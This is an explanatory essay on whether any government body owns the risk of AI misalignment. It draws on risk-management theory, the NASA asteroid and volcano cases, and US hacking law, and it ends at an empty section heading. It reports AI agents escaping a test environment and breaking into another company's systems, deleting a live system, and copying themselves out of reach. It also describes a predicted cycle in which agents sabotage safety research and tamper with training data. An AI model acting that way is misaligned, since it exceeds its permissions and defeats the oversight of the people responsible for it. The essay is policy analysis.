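# Which government body is responsible for AI misalignment?

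## Misalignment, and what it means for a government body to own a risk

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals, or uses means, that its developers and users did not intend. This can happen because developers train a modern AI model on large amounts of data and reward the outputs they prefer, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. The model may learn to pursue something different from what they meant to reward. The problem has become more pressing as companies use AI agents, which are models that operate computers for long stretches with little supervision. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

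Most governments have public bodies responsible for fraud, weapons proliferation and dangerous products. It is much less clear whether any government has one for misalignment. Some writers argue that no existing body is responsible for the risk and that governments neglect it as a result. Judging that claim requires care with several terms that legislators, companies and researchers use loosely.

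### Misalignment, misuse and loss of control

Suppose a hospital gives an AI agent the job of shortening its waiting list, and the agent does it by cancelling the referrals of patients who are slow to answer messages. This is misalignment, because the agent did something that nobody asked for and that nobody at the hospital or the developer would have approved.

Suppose a criminal tells a similar agent to write to patients in the hospital's name and ask for their bank details. The agent does what its user wants. This is misuse, in which a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm.

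Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. The hospital's managers would face it if they discovered the cancellations, revoked the agent's access, and then found that it had copied itself to servers they could not reach.

The Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) separates misuse from misalignment by which actor has bad intent, the user or the AI. It draws the line there because the remedies differ. A developer counters misuse by restricting access to dangerous capabilities, whereas for misalignment it tries to train a better model and also treats the model as an untrusted insider. The paper's definition of misalignment is fairly narrow, since the system must "knowingly" cause harm, in a broad sense of knowing. If an agent running a power grid overloads a line without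 knowing that the line needs maintenance, the paper calls that a mistake. A wider definition, based on goals and means that nobody intended, is probably more practical for a public body, because an official investigating an incident will rarely be able to establish what a model knew.

Real cases can involve both misuse and misalignment. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it steal its own weights, the numbers that make up the model. But progress on one problem does not carry over to the other, so a government that has dealt well with misuse could still be exposed to misalignment. Progress on one may even make the other worse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that an aligned system still creates a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse, and that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase that risk.

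Loss of control is harder to pin down because official definitions differ widely in how much they include. The code of practice under the EU AI Act describes it as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" (quoted in Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025, *STAMP/STPA informed characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*). Under the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scenario counts only if regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. A US Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal has a much broader definition, reproduced by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) in a report for the research organisation Apollo Research. It covers any system that pursues goals different from those its designers or operators intended, which makes nearly all misalignment a loss of control.

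Stix and colleagues warn that without a workable definition, officials may raise false alarms and miss early signs of the real thing. In February 2026, a parliamentary question asked how Britain's technology department defines loss of control and whether other departments share the definition. The minister's reply (Narayan, 2026, in *Artificial Intelligence*) gave no definition and instead described research by the country's AI Security Institute. Without a definition of what counts as an incident, it is difficult to decide who should respond.

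Misalignment is one of several causes of loss of control. Stix and colleagues list plain malfunction as another. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes adversarial cases, in which an AI system works against human control, from accidental ones, such as many systems interacting faster than people can supervise them. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) finds that the literature ties loss of control closely to misalignment, although people can lose control in other ways. Most misalignment also falls well short of loss of control, as it would if the hospital simply switched its agent off. A body responsible for loss of control would therefore miss much misalignment, while covering some problems that have other causes.

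### What an owner does

The term "risk owner" comes from risk management. The international standard vocabulary, which India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022), defines it as a "person or entity with the accountability and authority to manage risk". A body therefore owns a risk only if it has the power to act on it and must answer for the result. For governments, it makes sense to add a third requirement, that others expect the body to manage the risk.

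A government body's authority comes from its mandate, the tasks and powers that law or executive order gives it. In the United States, Congress delegates specific powers to federal agencies, according to a primer on AI liability in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. A body's mission is less formal. It is what the staff take their central job to be, and it may be narrower than the mandate. A customs service might have a legal duty to test imported toys for lead but see its main job as catching smugglers, and so test toys only in whatever time is left over.

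The standard divides risk management into steps such as identifying, analysing, evaluating, treating, monitoring and reviewing a risk. For a public body, these amount to five tasks: noticing the risk, assessing it, preventing harm by setting and enforcing rules, responding to incidents, and being accountable for the result.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does all five tasks for reactor accidents. It stations inspectors at power plants and requires operators to report abnormal events, so it notices problems early. Its engineers assess how likely an accident is and how bad it would be. It writes the safety rules, licenses the plants and can close them, as it did in 1987 at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania after learning that control-room staff slept on duty. It runs an operations centre for emergencies, and its commissioners have to explain themselves to Congress when something goes wrong.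 A body can own a risk while others do some of the work. The company runs the reactor, and state authorities would evacuate people living nearby. The five tasks can also be split between bodies. In American aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration writes and enforces the rules, while a separate board investigates crashes, partly so that the regulator does not judge its own performance.

When people complain that nobody is responsible for misalignment, they may mean that no government body has the job, that one has the job but lacks the power or skill to do it, or that several have parts of the job and none has the whole. A legislature can address the first problem by assigning the job to a body, the second by giving the existing body money and legal powers, and the third by making the bodies coordinate.

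Events in Washington in 2026 lent some support to each complaint. Gold reported for CNN in *‘It feels like early COVID’* that the White House seemed to have little consensus on who is ultimately responsible for AI oversight. The Office of the National Cyber Director, the Commerce Department, the Treasury and the Pentagon all had a part in it, which officials defended as right for a technology that affects so many industries. The Commerce Department's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had about 30 staff and less than $15 million a year. In May it announced voluntary testing agreements with three companies, and the White House had it delete the announcement.

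The problem in Britain looks more like a shortage of government powers. The AI Security Institute studies misaligned behaviour, so at least one body has the task of assessing it. But according to a summary by Whittaker in *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, concluded in September 2025 that the government lacks the powers it would need to intervene in an AI crisis.

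### The ownership argument

The argument that misalignment has no natural owner concerns the first of these complaints, that no body has the job. It runs as follows.

1. Public bodies act mainly on risks that their mandate and mission name.
2. The missions nearest to AI harm centre on a human wrongdoer, a hostile state or group, or a faulty product.
3. Misalignment can do harm, or build up unseen, with none of these present.
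4. No other body's mission covers it. So misalignment has no natural owner.
5. Risks without an owner get less attention and preparation than their severity warrants. So governments neglect misalignment.

Several writers have made parts of this argument, and the philosopher Toby Ord came close to the last step early on. In *Proposal for a New ‘Three Lines of Defence’ Approach*, Ord (2021) argued that the British government paid too little attention to extreme risks, including unaligned AI. He proposed eight "risk ownership units" inside departments, one of them for AI, under a chief risk officer who would be the single point of accountability. But his diagnosis concerned extreme risks in general and did not depend on the missions of particular agencies.

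Goldstein, in *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control*, separates malevolent people who use AI from models that go rogue, much as premises 2 and 3 do. He finds no national framework in the United States for either problem, and concludes that AI companies will have to take the lead. *Signals in the Noise*, by Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), comes closest to premise 4. They interviewed 14 practitioners about how to detect loss of control, and found no single institution that brings together the relevant clues from network traffic, financial records and institutional paperwork for this purpose. None of these writers makes the full argument from agencies' missions to neglect.

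Premise 1 would fail if agencies regularly took up serious risks that neither their mandate nor their mission names, without waiting for new instructions. Something like a test case occurred in 2026, when, as Gold reports, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos and Fable models temporarily. This shows that officials can stretch an old power to cover a new technology. But they were worried that people could get around the models' guardrails, which is mainly a concern about misuse. Because that kind of threat was already familiar, the episode does little to weaken the premise.

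A counterexample to premise 2 would be a body close to AI whose mission is defined by a type of harm or a dangerous activity, whatever the cause. Such missions exist in other fields. A nuclear regulator works to prevent meltdowns whether or not a saboteur is involved, and emergency planners prepare for floods that nobody caused. CAISI seems to fit the premise better, since *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes CAISI's focus as primarily cyber risks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

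The dispute over premise 3 is partly about facts and partly about blame. Bollinger and colleagues give an example of harm without a wrongdoer. In December 2025, a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business had a routine bug to fix, deleted and rebuilt the live system as the most efficient solution, and caused a 13-hour outage. In their view, the agent was working as designed. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) describes a "misalignment cycle", in which a company lets a misaligned agent do part of its AI research. The agent slows down safety work or tampers with training data, so the next, more capable model is misaligned too. Unlike the outage, this cycle is a predicted danger, and it could happen without anyone outside the company noticing.

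The objection is that somebody is always at fault. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) argues that saying a model "went rogue" misplaces accountability, and that the right question is how the system got so much authority. In the Amazon case, someone allowed an agent to delete a live system. One could also call a misaligned model a faulty product, which would give consumer regulators a claim to it. If every serious case involved a culpable person or a legal defect, premise 3 would be false.

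It is unclear whether the law works this way. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) points out that an autonomous system may have no human operator to hold responsible, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports experts' doubts that US law covers rogue agents at all. The objection also seems stronger for compensation than for prevention, because finding a careless manager after an accident does not give any public body the job of looking for one beforehand.

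Premise 4 is the easiest to refute, since one counterexample is enough, and it already looks too strong as a claim about the whole world. South Korea's AI Safety Institute has loss of control within its mandate, according to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. Stix and colleagues note that the EU code of practice requires developers to assess and mitigate the risk, that a California law requires them to report loss-of-control incidents, and that the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would have the Department of Energy evaluate the likelihood of loss of control. Whether these examples refute the premise depends on how many of the five tasks each body performs and whether its remit covers misalignment that falls short of loss of control. Even if premise 4 holds in a given country, it shows only that the risk has no natural owner, and a legislature can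 always appoint one.

Premise 5 combines a claim about causes with a claim about severity. The causal claim would be weaker if governments prepared no better for owned risks than for unowned ones. An example from Ord suggests that having an owner does not guarantee good preparation. Britain had a plan for pandemic influenza, but the plan made no provision for a lockdown.

There is no agreement on how severe the risk is. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within a century at roughly one in ten. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that experts disagree about both the likelihood and the severity of loss of control, and the House of Lords Library calls both uncertain. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* rates most components of the risk as only weakly plausible on present evidence, but allows that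 the danger may appear at capability levels nobody has tested yet.

This disagreement suggests that governments may have failed to act because the evidence does not persuade ministers, rather than because the risk lacks an owner. Narayan wrote that Britain would legislate "on the basis of evidence where any serious gaps exist", and the AI Security Institute's Alignment Project is distributing up to £27 million for research. Both explanations could be true, since a risk without an owner may also have nobody whose job is to gather the evidence. They can still be told apart, because if ownership is what matters, preparation should improve once a government appoints an owner, even while experts still disagree.

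## Why some serious risks have no owner

Misalignment is probably not the only orphan risk, meaning a serious risk for which no body is the risk owner. Very large volcanic eruptions are a fairly clear example, because no international organisation has the job of preparing for them. But governments also neglect risks that do have an owner. In 2005 the US Congress made NASA responsible for finding dangerous asteroids, and NASA spent very little on the search for the next five years. Supporting premise 5 of the ownership argument therefore requires some reason to think that the missing owner causes the neglect, as well as examples of orphan risks that governments neglect.

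It is not always obvious whether a risk has an owner. Sundaram and Mani (2025), in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, reviewed who governs events that could kill at least a tenth of the world's population. They found that governance tends to be organised by type of hazard, and that an institution may not realise that a hazard it governs could reach that scale. They also thought it almost impossible to say with certainty who would be responsible for such a catastrophe, since none has happened yet. So a risk can have an owner in its everyday form but not in its extreme form. For example, a ministry that deals with river flooding every winter may have no plan for a river that floods the capital.

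### Rarity, free-riding and mission

*The Tragedy of the Uncommons* (Wiener, 2016) argues that societies mismanage some catastrophes, called uncommons risks, because they happen too rarely for anyone to learn from experience. People who overuse a shared resource, such as a fishery, do get the chance to learn and can organise to stop.

Wiener names several causes of the neglect. One is the unavailability heuristic. People tend to judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of examples, so they underrate a danger that has none. Another is mass numbing, in which people's concern does not grow in proportion to the number of victims. A third is underdeterrence. The threat of a lawsuit makes companies careful only if someone could sue them and they could pay, and neither may be true after a catastrophe. Wiener adds that experts worry more than the public about uncommons risks, whereas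 the reverse is usually true for familiar dangers.

William Buzbee, an American environmental law scholar, proposed a different explanation in *Recognizing the Regulatory Commons* (2003). He examined problems that many regulators could address but none does. Urban sprawl is an example, since local planners, state transport departments and federal agencies all influence it. A regulator that takes on such a problem has to build expertise and fight whoever profits from the status quo, while the others share the benefit. If it does nothing, voters will struggle to tell which body to blame. Each regulator therefore has a reason to leave the problem to the others, a situation Buzbee called a regulatory commons.

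The political scientist James Q. Wilson offered a third explanation in *Bureaucracy* (1989). He thought American agencies were less eager to take on work than their reputation suggests. Their heads value autonomy, so they prefer tasks that no other agency performs and that resemble what their staff already do. They avoid tasks that differ much from the agency's core mission. If a legislature imposes one anyway, the agency gives it less energy and money than its main work. J. Edgar Hoover, for example, kept the FBI out of drug enforcement for decades, partly because he feared that drug dealers would corrupt his agents.

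These explanations lead to different predictions. If rarity is the problem, governments should pay more attention once the harm becomes familiar, however they divide up the work. If the problem is a regulatory commons, familiarity may not help much, and neglect should be worst where many bodies could act and end when one of them is visibly responsible. On Wilson's account, the number of bodies matters less, because even a single agency may neglect a task that does not fit its mission. Assigning the task by law would change little unless it suits the agency that receives it or the legislature sets up a separate body. Wilson's account also implies that agencies will take up the parts of a new problem that resemble their existing work.

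### The volunteer's dilemma

The volunteer's dilemma, a game the sociologist Andreas Diekmann described in 1985, makes Buzbee's point more precise. Suppose several agencies each gain *b* if at least one of them monitors AI agents for signs of misalignment. Monitoring costs each agency that does it *c*, which is less than *b*. The agencies decide at the same time, without consulting each other.

A lone agency acts, because it gains *b* − *c* by acting and nothing otherwise. With *n* agencies, each would prefer that another one paid. In the symmetric mixed equilibrium, every agency stays out with the same probability *q*, and *q* is such that acting and staying out are equally attractive. Acting is worth *b* − *c*. Staying out is worth *b* if at least one of the other *n* − 1 agencies acts, which has probability 1 − *q*^(*n*−1). Therefore:

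*b* − *c* = *b*(1 − *q*^(*n*−1)), so *q* = (*c*/*b*)^(1/(*n*−1))

The chance that nobody acts is *q*^*n*, which equals (*c*/*b*)^(*n*/(*n*−1)). The table gives this chance for a light burden, where *c* is a fifth of *b*, and a heavy one, where *c* is three fifths of *b*.

| Number of agencies | Nobody acts, *c*/*b* = 0.2 | Nobody acts, *c*/*b* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 4% | 36% |
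| 5 | 13% | 53% |
| 10 | 17% | 57% |
| Very many | near 20% | near 60% |

Adding agencies makes it more likely that nobody acts. For the cheap task, each agency acts with a probability of 80% if there are two agencies, but only 33% if there are five. The chance that nobody acts never exceeds *c*/*b*, however, so free-riding alone does not explain why governments would ignore a cheap and valuable task for decades. That chance can be higher for expensive tasks. Monitoring misalignment may be one of these, since an agency would have to hire scarce specialists and obtain access to the companies' models.

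The game also has *n* equilibria, one for each agency, in which that agency always acts and the others rely on it. Agencies of equal standing have no obvious way to settle on one of these, but a law naming a lead agency would settle the choice. This is the simplest theoretical reason for having an owner, and part of the wider case for merging responsibilities in one body.

Most of the model's assumptions don't hold for real agencies. Agencies talk to each other and can watch for years to see whether anyone acts. Acting is easier for some than for others, so everyone may expect the agency with the most relevant expertise to go first. One agency's effort may not be enough, because the agency that notices a problem often lacks the power to stop it.

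The model also assumes that the agency that acts gains no more than the others. In practice, a new task can bring staff, money and prestige. If these rewards exceed *c*, every agency wants the job, and the likely result is duplication and rivalry rather than neglect. But an agency that takes on a risk may also be blamed when something goes wrong, which raises *c*. If *c* exceeds *b*, an agency does nothing even if no other agency could act. Wilson's explanation fits here, since a task far from an agency's mission is hard for it to learn and earns it little credit with its usual supporters.

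### What officials said about responsibility

There is little direct evidence of how officials think about these risks. For *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, Nathan and Hyams (2021) interviewed 16 people who worked on AI or biotechnology policy. Some were civil servants with the British government, the US Congress, the United Nations or the European Commission, and others came from civil society groups and companies. Nathan and Hyams started with trusted contacts, who led them to other interviewees. In interviews of 30 to 80 minutes, held from late 2019 through 2020, they asked open questions about the dangers of technology over the next 50 to 100 years, how well current governance dealt with them and what stood in the way of doing better. They then coded the transcripts and grouped the codes into themes.

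Interviewees generally doubted that existing arrangements would work. One interviewee, who had written an AI policy, was unsure what the international response would be if AI rapidly developed powerful and possibly malign capabilities. In late 2019, an adviser on epidemics pointed out that the United States changed how it thought about threats to the homeland only after the attacks of September 11, and feared that pandemic preparedness would also change only after a disaster. Both the example and the prediction fit Wiener's account.

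An international civil servant gave an answer closer to premise 1. The official said that staff at the World Bank and the World Health Organization had no incentive to look at risk, and that they responded to mandates from member states, the daily news, and rival UN agencies that might win a bigger budget or mandate. Another interviewee described helping a congressional staff member change a small piece of wording in a directive, after which a significant amount of money went to ethics research on one such risk. The interviewee said the member of Congress did not really care about the subject. If this account is right, the wording of a mandate can matter even when the politician behind it has little interest in the risk.

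The remarks about rivalry don't fit easily with Buzbee's explanation, because agencies that fight over territory are not leaving work to each other. A health security specialist said that "turf battles" and "mission creep" would defeat any neat system a reformer might design. Agencies may compete for tasks that bring money and avoid those that bring only blame, but Nathan and Hyams did not set out to test this.

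Nathan and Hyams think catastrophic risk often "falls between the cracks" almost by accident, because politicians have too little time and attention. One interviewee compared lawmakers to single parents with three jobs. National risk registers, in which governments list the main dangers to a country, are one way to keep such risks on the agenda. But Nathan and Hyams also identify neglect that comes from economic and military competition and from the pressure of elections, and they expect it to be much harder to remedy. A better division of labour would help with accidental neglect, but it would do less where governments have a reason not to act.

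The study gives premise 1 limited support. The sixteen interviewees were found partly through personal contacts and do not represent policymakers in general, nor do the researchers claim that they do. The interviews also predate the current generation of AI systems. They record what some officials believed about their institutions, which may differ from how the institutions behave.

### How NASA came to own asteroids

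Impacts by large asteroids are extremely rare, yet the risk has an owner. NASA began research on the problem in 1992. In 1994 the House Science Committee asked it to find the asteroids and comets wider than a kilometre that cross the Earth's orbit, and in 1998 NASA set up a program office, according to a history by the American Institute of Physics.

In 2005, Congress added detecting hazardous asteroids and comets, and warning of them, to the purposes in NASA's founding law, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025). Congress also set NASA a target of finding 90% of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres across by 2020.

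Congress provided no money for this search. *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%* (Dreier, 2019) found that the search had less than $4 million a year for the first five years, about 0.02% of NASA's spending and less than its headquarters staff spent on travel. Planetary defense spending then rose to $20.4 million in 2012, $40.5 million in 2014 and $157 million in 2019.

Dreier, head of space policy at the Planetary Society, an advocacy group, thinks NASA's plans for human spaceflight explain the timing of the money better than a National Research Council report in early 2010, though the report helped. The arguments for searching had not changed since 2005. But the Obama administration cancelled a return to the Moon and decided to send astronauts to an asteroid instead, so NASA needed to find suitable asteroids. Its budget request for 2011 justified the extra money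 partly on those grounds. The next doubling, in 2014, accompanied a plan to tow a small asteroid into orbit around the Moon.

Dreier thinks the funding increase for 2014 was unlikely to be a response to the meteor that exploded over Chelyabinsk, Russia, in February 2013 and injured more than 1,000 people, because the White House had already settled its request for that year. He attributes the later growth to local interests. Congress began paying for DART, a mission to knock an asteroid off course, before NASA had formally proposed it. The Maryland laboratory that managed DART was about to run out of planetary missions to build.

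The money did have results. More than 26,000 of the roughly 38,000 near-Earth objects known in April 2025 were discovered after September 2014, and in September 2022 NASA showed that it could change an asteroid's orbit. Progress has been slower towards the legal target Congress set, which was to find 90% of 140-metre objects by 2020. The NASA Office of Inspector General put the share found at about 10% in 2014. Dreier gives 40% for January 2019, and the estimate for April 2025 was 45%. These percentages depend on estimates of how many such objects exist, so the comparison over time is rough.

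This history fits Wiener's explanation in some respects. Specialists had to persuade politicians of a danger that hardly anyone had experienced. The House committee also made its request in 1994, when astronomers watched a comet hit Jupiter, so the danger was perhaps easier to imagine than usual. But Congress gave the risk an owner, and spending began to grow, before the Chelyabinsk meteor, so rarity may have delayed action but did not prevent it. Public indifference does not seem to have been a lasting obstacle either, since six in ten Americans told the Pew Research Center in 2023 that monitoring asteroids should be a top priority for NASA.

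Wilson's explanation fits NASA's case better. NASA had the mandate from 2005, but its staff and its supporters in Congress cared mainly about exploration, and the search stayed tiny until it became useful for exploration. For premise 1, this suggests that an agency's mission matters at least as much as its legal mandate. An agency may do little about a risk that the law names if its staff see that risk as marginal to their job.

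This case gives premise 5 mixed support. Naming an owner led to little preparation for five years, and some of the causation may run the other way, since Congress named one because some of its members already cared about asteroids. But the mandate set a legal target, which let NASA's inspector general show in 2014 that the agency was falling short. The audit also found that only one full-time employee oversaw the whole program. The inspector general's office later said the audit gave officials the justification they needed to create a Planetary Defense Coordination Office in January 2016. After NASA missed the 2020 deadline, Congress required it to report every year until it reaches 90%.

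The office is still thinly staffed. In May 2025 it had one full-time civil servant overseeing it, with help from a contractor. David, a Space.com columnist, writes that the job could pass to the US Space Force, which has much more money, because NASA's budget is uncertain. NASA is also responsible for only part of the risk. *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (Rhodes and Kemp, 2024) finds that international arrangements cover detection, warning and deflection reasonably well, but that coping with an impact would depend mostly on general disaster services.

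### Why very large eruptions still have no owner

Rarity is a weaker explanation for volcanoes than for asteroids, because a catastrophic eruption is more likely than a catastrophic asteroid impact. In a 2022 *Nature* article comparing the two, volcanic risk researchers Mike Cassidy and Lara Mani put the chance of a magnitude 7 eruption in the next hundred years at one in six, according to a University of Cambridge summary. Mani says such an eruption would have an effect on the climate comparable to that of a kilometre-wide asteroid, and is hundreds of times more likely. The last magnitude 7 eruption, in Indonesia in 1815, killed an estimated 100,000 people locally. It lowered global temperatures by about a degree, and harvests failed, leading to famine and unrest.

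Rhodes and Kemp estimate that still larger super-eruptions happen about once every 17,000 years, compared with one globally catastrophic asteroid impact in several hundred thousand years. They find no global organisation with a mandate to manage volcanic risk and no standard international system of alert levels.

Many bodies handle part of the risk from large volcanic eruptions. Rhodes and Kemp list a scientific association linking 80 observatories in 33 countries, a US government program that sends experts and equipment to volcanic crises abroad, and a UNESCO program on geological hazards that mentions super-eruptions but does not appear to work on them. Nine centres warn airlines about volcanic ash, which suggests that a specific service is possible when an industry needs one. Nobody has a similar responsibility for the world's food supply if an eruption dims the sun for a year or two.

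The gaps in volcano monitoring are fairly basic. Cassidy and Mani report that only 27% of eruptions since 1950 had a seismometer nearby, and that volcanologists have been asking for a dedicated monitoring satellite for more than 20 years. Gammon (2022), in *People need to think bigger about volcanic catastrophes*, quotes Cassidy as saying that pandemics receive $10 billion a year and volcanoes "next to nothing". He and Mani are arguing for more money for their own field, so such comparisons warrant some caution. But the complaint about ownership also appears in the World Meteorological Organization's *Advancing Early Warnings for Volcanic Hazards* (2025). This account of a workshop with 100 experts describes unclear institutional mandates in some countries, fragmented mandates that make warnings less effective, and unclear legal responsibilities for responding.

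The contrast with asteroids counts against rarity as the main explanation. Both catastrophes lie outside living memory, yet a huge eruption is likelier than an asteroid strike and has received less organised attention. Buzbee's explanation fits better. NASA was the obvious body to look for asteroids and could do most of the work alone, whereas the dangerous volcanoes are spread over many countries and a large eruption would concern ministries of agriculture, health, transport and trade in all of them. Wilson's explanation fits too, since feeding the world through a volcanic winter is far from a geological survey's mission.

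The two cases also differ in whether the disaster can be prevented. Engineers can deflect an asteroid, but nobody can yet prevent an eruption, and governments may prefer to spend money on a problem they can solve. Cassidy and Mani reply that better monitoring and preparation would save many lives, and that deflecting asteroids also seemed inconceivable until fairly recently. Still, the comparison supports premise 5 but doesn't prove it, because we can't tell how much of the neglect comes from the missing owner and how much from the lack of a remedy.

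### Which explanation fits misalignment

A decade ago, misalignment looked like an uncommons risk, because hardly anyone outside a small group of researchers worried about it and there were few real cases. It no longer looks like one. AI agents have deleted live systems and broken out of a test environment into another company's computers, and such incidents are now frequent enough for officials to learn from experience.

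The public has also become worried about AI. In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, 51% of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 15% of AI experts. This is the reverse of the pattern Wiener describes for uncommons risks. But it is weak evidence about misalignment, because people who worry about AI may be thinking of their jobs or fake videos, and many of the experts build AI for a living.

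In 2026, it was still unclear who in Washington was responsible for AI oversight. If rarity had been the main obstacle, governments would probably have responded strongly by now, perhaps too strongly. Sunstein and Zeckhauser's *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* points out that people tend to take excessive precautions against dangers that come easily to mind and neglect those that do not.

Of the three explanations, Wilson's seems to fit the evidence best. The Commerce Department's export controls against Anthropic and the work of its testing centre both dealt mainly with the parts of the problem that resembled familiar threats, as his account implies they would. Buzbee's idea of a regulatory commons, in which many bodies could take the lead, helps to explain why nobody dealt with the rest. This judgement rests on a few episodes in one country, and other governments may have behaved differently.

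Wiener's explanation still applies to the most extreme AI risks. Nobody has experienced a permanent loss of control over an AI system, and a company that caused one could probably not pay for the damage, so the threat of a lawsuit may not deter it enough. Governments have built observatories and warning centres in response to frequent small volcanic eruptions, but this has not led them to prepare for a magnitude 7 eruption. Frequent small AI incidents could similarly lead governments to assign responsibility for outages and break-ins but not for a permanent loss of control.

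None of the three explanations accounts well for why the White House had the testing centre delete its announcement of agreements with AI companies, since the centre was willing to act and the White House was the obstacle. The reason is unclear, but the episode recalls the harder kind of neglect that Nathan and Hyams describe. If a government holds back because it fears that its companies will fall behind foreign rivals, making one body responsible for misalignment would not remove that fear, and the government might not want that body to use its powers.

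Where that obstacle is absent, the choice of owner matters a good deal. NASA had the telescopes and scientists to look for asteroids, yet it did little until the search served a goal it already had. An agency whose staff were trained to catch criminals or foreign spies would be less prepared to work on misalignment than NASA was to look for asteroids, and adding misalignment to its mandate might change very little about how they spend their time.

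## Why police, security services and consumer regulators fit misalignment poorly

Premises 2 and 3 of the ownership argument depend mainly on police, security services and consumer regulators, because people would normally call them about a crime, a foreign threat or a dangerous product. If the premises are right, all three can miss misalignment because it can occur without a wrongdoer, an enemy or a faulty product. The United States is the best test of both premises because, from July 2026, its prosecutors, regulators and legislators had to decide what to do about AI agents that had broken into other organisations' computers without being asked.

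### Criminal law when nobody intended the break-in

Most serious crimes require both an act and a state of mind, which lawyers call the mental element. Someone who takes another person's coat from a restaurant by mistake is not a thief. Criminal law commonly grades states of mind. People act intentionally if they aim at a result, knowingly if they are practically certain of it, recklessly if they see a serious risk and take it without good reason, and negligently if they should have seen the risk but did not.

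The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, mostly requires intent. *AI Gone Rogue*, an alert from the law firm Ballard Spahr (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), lists among the Act's main offences intentionally accessing a protected computer without authorisation and obtaining information, accessing one with intent to defraud, and knowingly transmitting code in order to cause damage. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, reports that Justice Department guidance also requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised.

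Suppose an engineer asks an AI agent to finish a market report. One figure is missing, so the agent guesses the password to a competitor's database and copies the figure. As the law firm Alston & Bird (2026) points out, a rogue agent need not be malicious, and may pursue its assigned goal by methods its operators did not authorise. Prosecutors cannot charge the agent, because it is not a person, and the engineer neither intended the access nor knew about it.

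At a Senate hearing in September 2026, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, said that reports of OpenAI's summer incidents would read like an indictment with a confession attached if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". The substitution matters legally because American companies can be guilty of crimes that their employees commit at work, partly for the company's benefit. But the Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* notes, in discussing civil wrongs, that an employer is liable for an employee's conduct only if the employee has committed a wrong. If an AI agent cannot commit a wrong, the company is not liable by this route. The headline of Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) summarizes a federal appeals court's similar position that an AI agent can't violate hacking law, but its user might.

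Cohen and colleagues think prosecutors could rely on recklessness. One offence in the Act covers a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and recklessly causes damage as a result. They argue that a company might be reckless if it switched off a capable model's safeguards and left the model connected to outside networks. However, in the wording they quote, recklessness applies only to causing the damage, and the access must still be intentional.

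The two precedents they cite have the same weakness, which is that both involve deliberate acts. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of a man whose self-replicating program spread through university, government and military computers and did damage. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a court allowed a claim that Porsche's remote software update had harmed a vehicle's system. Morris meant his program to enter other people's computers, and Porsche meant to send the update, but a company that tried to confine its agents to a sandbox (a closed test environment) did not intend them to enter anyone else's computer.

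Several experts doubt that a prosecution would succeed. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not consider a charge under the Act as it stands. Ryan Calo of the University of Washington's Tech Policy Lab thinks a criminal case is unlikely to succeed. He says a company would have to be at least reckless, by which he means substantially certain that the crime would occur. That is a stricter test than recklessness usually involves. *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026) reports a similar view among legal experts, who point to the lack of evidence that anyone designed the models to break into other networks.

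The technology lawyer Elimu Kajunju, however, argues that only the first company to have such an incident could say it did not know what its agents might do. After several incidents, Kajunju argues, a company that has another one has at least acted knowingly. Calo agrees that it should now be easier to show that a company could have foreseen the danger. This argument is fairly strong for repeats of a familiar incident, although knowing that an agent might break in somewhere is still different from intending it to enter a particular computer. It is much weaker for a kind of misalignment that nobody has seen before. An article in Just Security adds that the unpredictability of generative AI arguably shields developers, because the law typically requires proof that they acted knowingly or wilfully, which is harder to show when they understand their model poorly.

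These are problems with current statutes, and legislators could fix them. Drunk driving, for example, is already a crime even when the driver means no harm and nobody gets hurt. The law firm Mishcon de Reya sees a similar gap in Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 and asks whether recklessly or negligently releasing a system that can cause serious cyber harm should be an offence. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, suggests that Congress may need to act because hacking law assumes that a human intended the break-in.

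So far, the US government's instructions to prosecutors have focused on people who misuse AI. An executive order of June 2026, quoted by Cohen and colleagues, directs the Attorney General to prioritise cases against anyone who "utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer". Police do sometimes act before anyone is hurt, for example against people plotting an attack, but the crimes of attempt and conspiracy depend even more heavily on intent.

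### Security services without an adversary

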